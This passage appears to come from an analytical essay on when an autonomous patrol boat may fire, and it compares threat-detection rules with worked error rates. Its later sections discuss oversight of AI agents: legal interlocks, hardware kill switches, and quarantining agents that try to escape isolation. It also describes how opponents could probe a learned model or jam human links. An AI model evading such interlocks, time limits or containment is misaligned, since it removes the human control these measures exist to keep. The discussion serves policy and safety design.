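The patrol boat's own movement can also make another craft meet the criteria on the list. If the software measures speed by how quickly the gap is closing, a fishing boat moving at 10 knots toward a patrol boat doing 20 appears to be approaching at 30. Two rival patrol boats with the same software, heading toward each other at 15 knots each, could each classify the other as a threat. Captain Rogers had a similar problem when Vincennes moved under an air corridor and its crew then treated the airliner's constant bearing as suspicious. The software should therefore use the other craft's own speed and course, and ignore any distance the patrol boat has closed itself.

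**A learned intent score.** A model trained on past encounters scores each craft, and the patrol boat fires if the score exceeds a cut-off. The example assumes that 90 per cent of attackers and 1 per cent of harmless craft score above it, so the model makes half as many errors of each kind as the list.

Such a model would be difficult to train because real attacks are rare, and most of the examples would have to come from simulations or from officers' opinions about which craft were threatening. An opponent could also test the model by sending harmless craft toward the patrol boat in different ways and noting which approaches drew no fire. If attackers copied those approaches and half of the attackers escaped detection, the model would miss 100 attackers and still fire on 98 harmless craft, which is worse on both counts than waiting for a hostile act.

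The model may also react to behaviour that the patrol boat caused. Suppose a fishing boat gets a slightly raised score, so the patrol boat moves closer. The frightened crew speed up and turn sharply to get away, and the score rises again. A model trained on encounters in which patrols approached suspicious boats could easily learn to treat this frightened behaviour as a sign of hostility. Because the score combines many features, the people supervising it might not notice.

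**Hostile acts only.** The patrol boat may fire only when its sensors detect an attack. This nearly eliminates wrongful shots, though a sensor might still mistake a flare or celebratory gunfire for an attack. The example assumes this mistake occurs with 1 harmless craft in 1,000.

The 80 boats carrying explosives all get through, because their first hostile act is the explosion. The gunmen can be stopped, but only after they have fired, possibly at the tanker's crew. An opponent who knows the rule would switch to explosives, and then all 200 attacks would succeed.

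The patrol boat can also provoke the hostile act. If it speeds toward a foreign boat in disputed waters, the other crew may fire a warning burst, which the software will record as an attack. Iranian gunboats may have been giving a similar warning when they fired near the helicopter from Vincennes. A rule that permits fire only after a hostile act therefore needs limits on where the patrol boat may go and how close it may come to other boats.

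The list stops 40 more attackers than this rule but fires on 186 more harmless craft, so it is better only if a missed attack is more than about 4.7 times as bad as a wrongful shot. With a crew aboard the tanker, some commanders would judge a missed attack to be that much worse.

**A staged response.** The patrol boat starts with the least harmful step and continues only if the craft keeps coming. Because the early steps hurt nobody, they can have a loose trigger. In the example, 95 per cent of attackers and 10 per cent of harmless craft set it off, and the sequence then works as follows:

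1. The patrol boat moves aside and warns the 190 attackers and 980 harmless craft by radio, siren and flare. Nine in ten of the harmless craft turn away, which leaves 98. No attackers do.
2. It drops a floating line that tangles propellers. This stops four in five of the remaining craft, including 152 attackers and about 78 harmless craft.
3. A human operator looks at the last 38 attackers and 20 or so harmless craft, and approves lethal force against nine in ten of the attackers and a quarter of the harmless craft.

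Ten of the 14 missed attackers never triggered the sequence. A craft travelling at 30 knots reaches the tanker two minutes after passing the patrol boat, so the operator has to decide quickly.

The results depend heavily on the warnings and the operator's decisions. If warnings turned away only half the harmless craft, about 98 of them would reach the operator instead of 20. An operator who then approved every request would fire on all 98, as many as would be fired on under the learned score. A disabled attacker also counts as stopped in these figures, though gunmen aboard a drifting boat could still shoot.

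The order of the steps resembles a military checkpoint procedure, but the patrol boat can also move out of the way and see how the other boat responds, which soldiers at a checkpoint can rarely do. A fishing boat on its way to port will carry on, while an attacker that wants to hit the patrol boat will turn to follow it. The test is less useful for identifying a threat to the tanker, because both a harmless boat and an attacker might keep heading toward the tanker.

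Opponents could exploit the staged response by sending more boats at once than one operator could assess. They could also approach and turn away night after night, until the operator stopped taking the alarms seriously or the supply of lines ran out. If they jammed the radio link, nobody could approve lethal force, and 48 attackers would get through.

The early steps might also cause the violence they are meant to prevent. A foreign crew could mistake a flare for a weapon and shoot back, which the patrol boat would then detect as a hostile act. Moving aside is less likely to provoke the crew than firing anything, which is a good reason to try it first.

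### When no human can answer

The jammed link is the strongest argument for letting the patrol boat fire before an attack. In the example, 38 boats have ignored every warning and escaped the line, and they may be two minutes from the tanker. Waiting for a hostile act would let the boats with explosives reach it. All 38 are attackers, but the software cannot distinguish them from the 20 harmless craft it also has to deal with. Firing on all 58 would stop 38 attackers and hit 20 harmless craft, a better ratio than with either the list or the learned score.

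CNAS argues more generally against requiring a human at every step. Its example is an American air-dropped weapon that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition finds its own target within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators. CNAS also warns that a blanket requirement for supervision could lead commanders to use less precise weapons, which would kill more civilians. It proposes that a human decide to start the sequence, which the machine may then complete within set limits.

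That proposal fits an attack better than it fits anticipatory self-defence. The commander who sends 40 munitions at a column of tanks has already decided to attack those tanks, whereas the one who switches on the patrol boat has not decided to attack anybody and hopes that the boat will never fire. If it does, the software will have decided that a particular craft was a threat.

The Pentagon has rejected a weapon over a similar concern. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small flying weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack anything that matched its library of targets. According to CNAS, it passed its tests, but defence officials never fielded it. They feared it would hit the wrong things, especially if it searched a larger area or for longer. A radio link to an operator would have helped, but would have added cost and given opponents something to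 attack.

An anticipatory permission for the patrol boat would therefore need several conditions:

- People must be in danger, and firing must be the last chance to protect them.
- The craft must have ignored warnings of more than one kind, and the patrol boat must have checked that its own radio, lights and sensors were working.
- A commander must have switched on the permission for a particular area and a short period, knowing what traffic to expect there.
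- Harmless crews must have a simple and well-publicised way to show that they are harmless, such as stopping or leaving a marked zone.
- Tests on local traffic must show that harmless craft almost never match the pattern.

The testing condition is harder to meet when fewer craft are hostile. Suppose the commander wants the number of attackers stopped to exceed the number of harmless craft hit, and the pattern detects 80 per cent of attackers. If 1 craft in 50 is hostile, the pattern must match fewer than about 1.6 per cent of harmless craft, so the fixed list, which matches 2 per cent, would fail. If only 1 in 1,000 is hostile, the limit falls to about 0.08 per cent.

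A statistical rule of thumb shows how much testing this would take. If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. The patrol boat would therefore need about 185 harmless encounters without a false match in the dangerous waters, and about 3,750 in the quiet ones. Those encounters would have to resemble real traffic, and new software might require a new set of tests. A navy could collect the encounters without firing by running the software on crewed ships and recording when it would have fired. This would also begin a count of harmless encounters, which the military record lacks.

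A missile in flight meets the testing condition much more easily than a speedboat does, because harmless traffic so rarely resembles one.

### Checks that run while the system operates

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal and technical framework for AI agents that would add an outside check and a time limit to an autonomous system's authority. AI agents are systems that choose and take actions toward a goal without a human approving each one. The paper's definition expressly includes autonomous weapons as well as software.

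Under the framework, an independent registry would link every agent to a person or organisation legally responsible for it. A machine-readable document would set out what the agent may do. Before each action, a component called a legal interlock would check the action against that document. The interlock could refuse an action outside the agent's authority or refer it to a human, and it would record each decision.

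The interlock resembles Arkin's governor, but it also names a responsible person and keeps a record that investigators can use. Neither addition prevents errors caused by false inputs. If the document authorises the patrol boat to fire on craft that show hostile intent, and the sensors wrongly report hostile intent from a fishing boat, the interlock will treat the shot as authorised.

For drones and other physical systems, Blycha and colleagues propose building some of the limits into the hardware. The system's authority would expire after a set time without a connection, and a command withdrawing that authority would trigger a physical stop. This would serve much the same purpose as Leys's proposed ceasefire signal.

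A time limit on the permission would also give the opponent another reason to jam the link, because jamming it for long enough would disarm the patrol boat. A short limit would leave the tanker exposed during a long attack, while a long one could keep an outdated order in force. Letting different powers expire at different times could reduce the problem. The authority to fire on hostile intent could lapse within minutes, the authority to answer a hostile act could last longer, and the boat could keep its ability to move away and warn others for as long as it had fuel.

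The framework is still a proposal, and Blycha and colleagues list testing it among the open questions. Their paper also describes a related commercial platform, launched by the chip company NVIDIA in September 2026, that confines each software agent to an isolated part of a computer. If an agent tries to get out, separate hardware can quarantine it. Weapons could usefully follow the same principle of stopping software with a mechanism that does not depend on that software.

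Software agents that defend computer networks would have to make a similar choice about when to respond, often with less time. The framework's definition covers these agents. According to CNAS, the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons did not, because it excluded systems for cyberspace operations. The SROE's older guidance on information operations is still relevant because it sets a preference for temporary and minimal effects on the attacker's systems and any intermediary systems.

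Attackers often work through intermediary systems, which are computers that belong to somebody else. A defensive agent that permanently disabled the machine sending the attack might shut down a hospital's server that the attacker had taken over. The agent could usually protect its own network by blocking the connection instead, and it could reverse the block in seconds if it had made a mistake.

Companies face the same shortage of time. Blycha and colleagues cite an August 2026 report by two Australian financial regulators on cyber threats from advanced AI. Participants in the regulators' meetings stressed that boards must decide before a crisis who has authority to escalate a response, because there may be little chance to ask during one. For an automated defender, that means deciding in advance which connections it may cut by itself, and which actions against other people's systems must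 wait for a human even if the attack continues.
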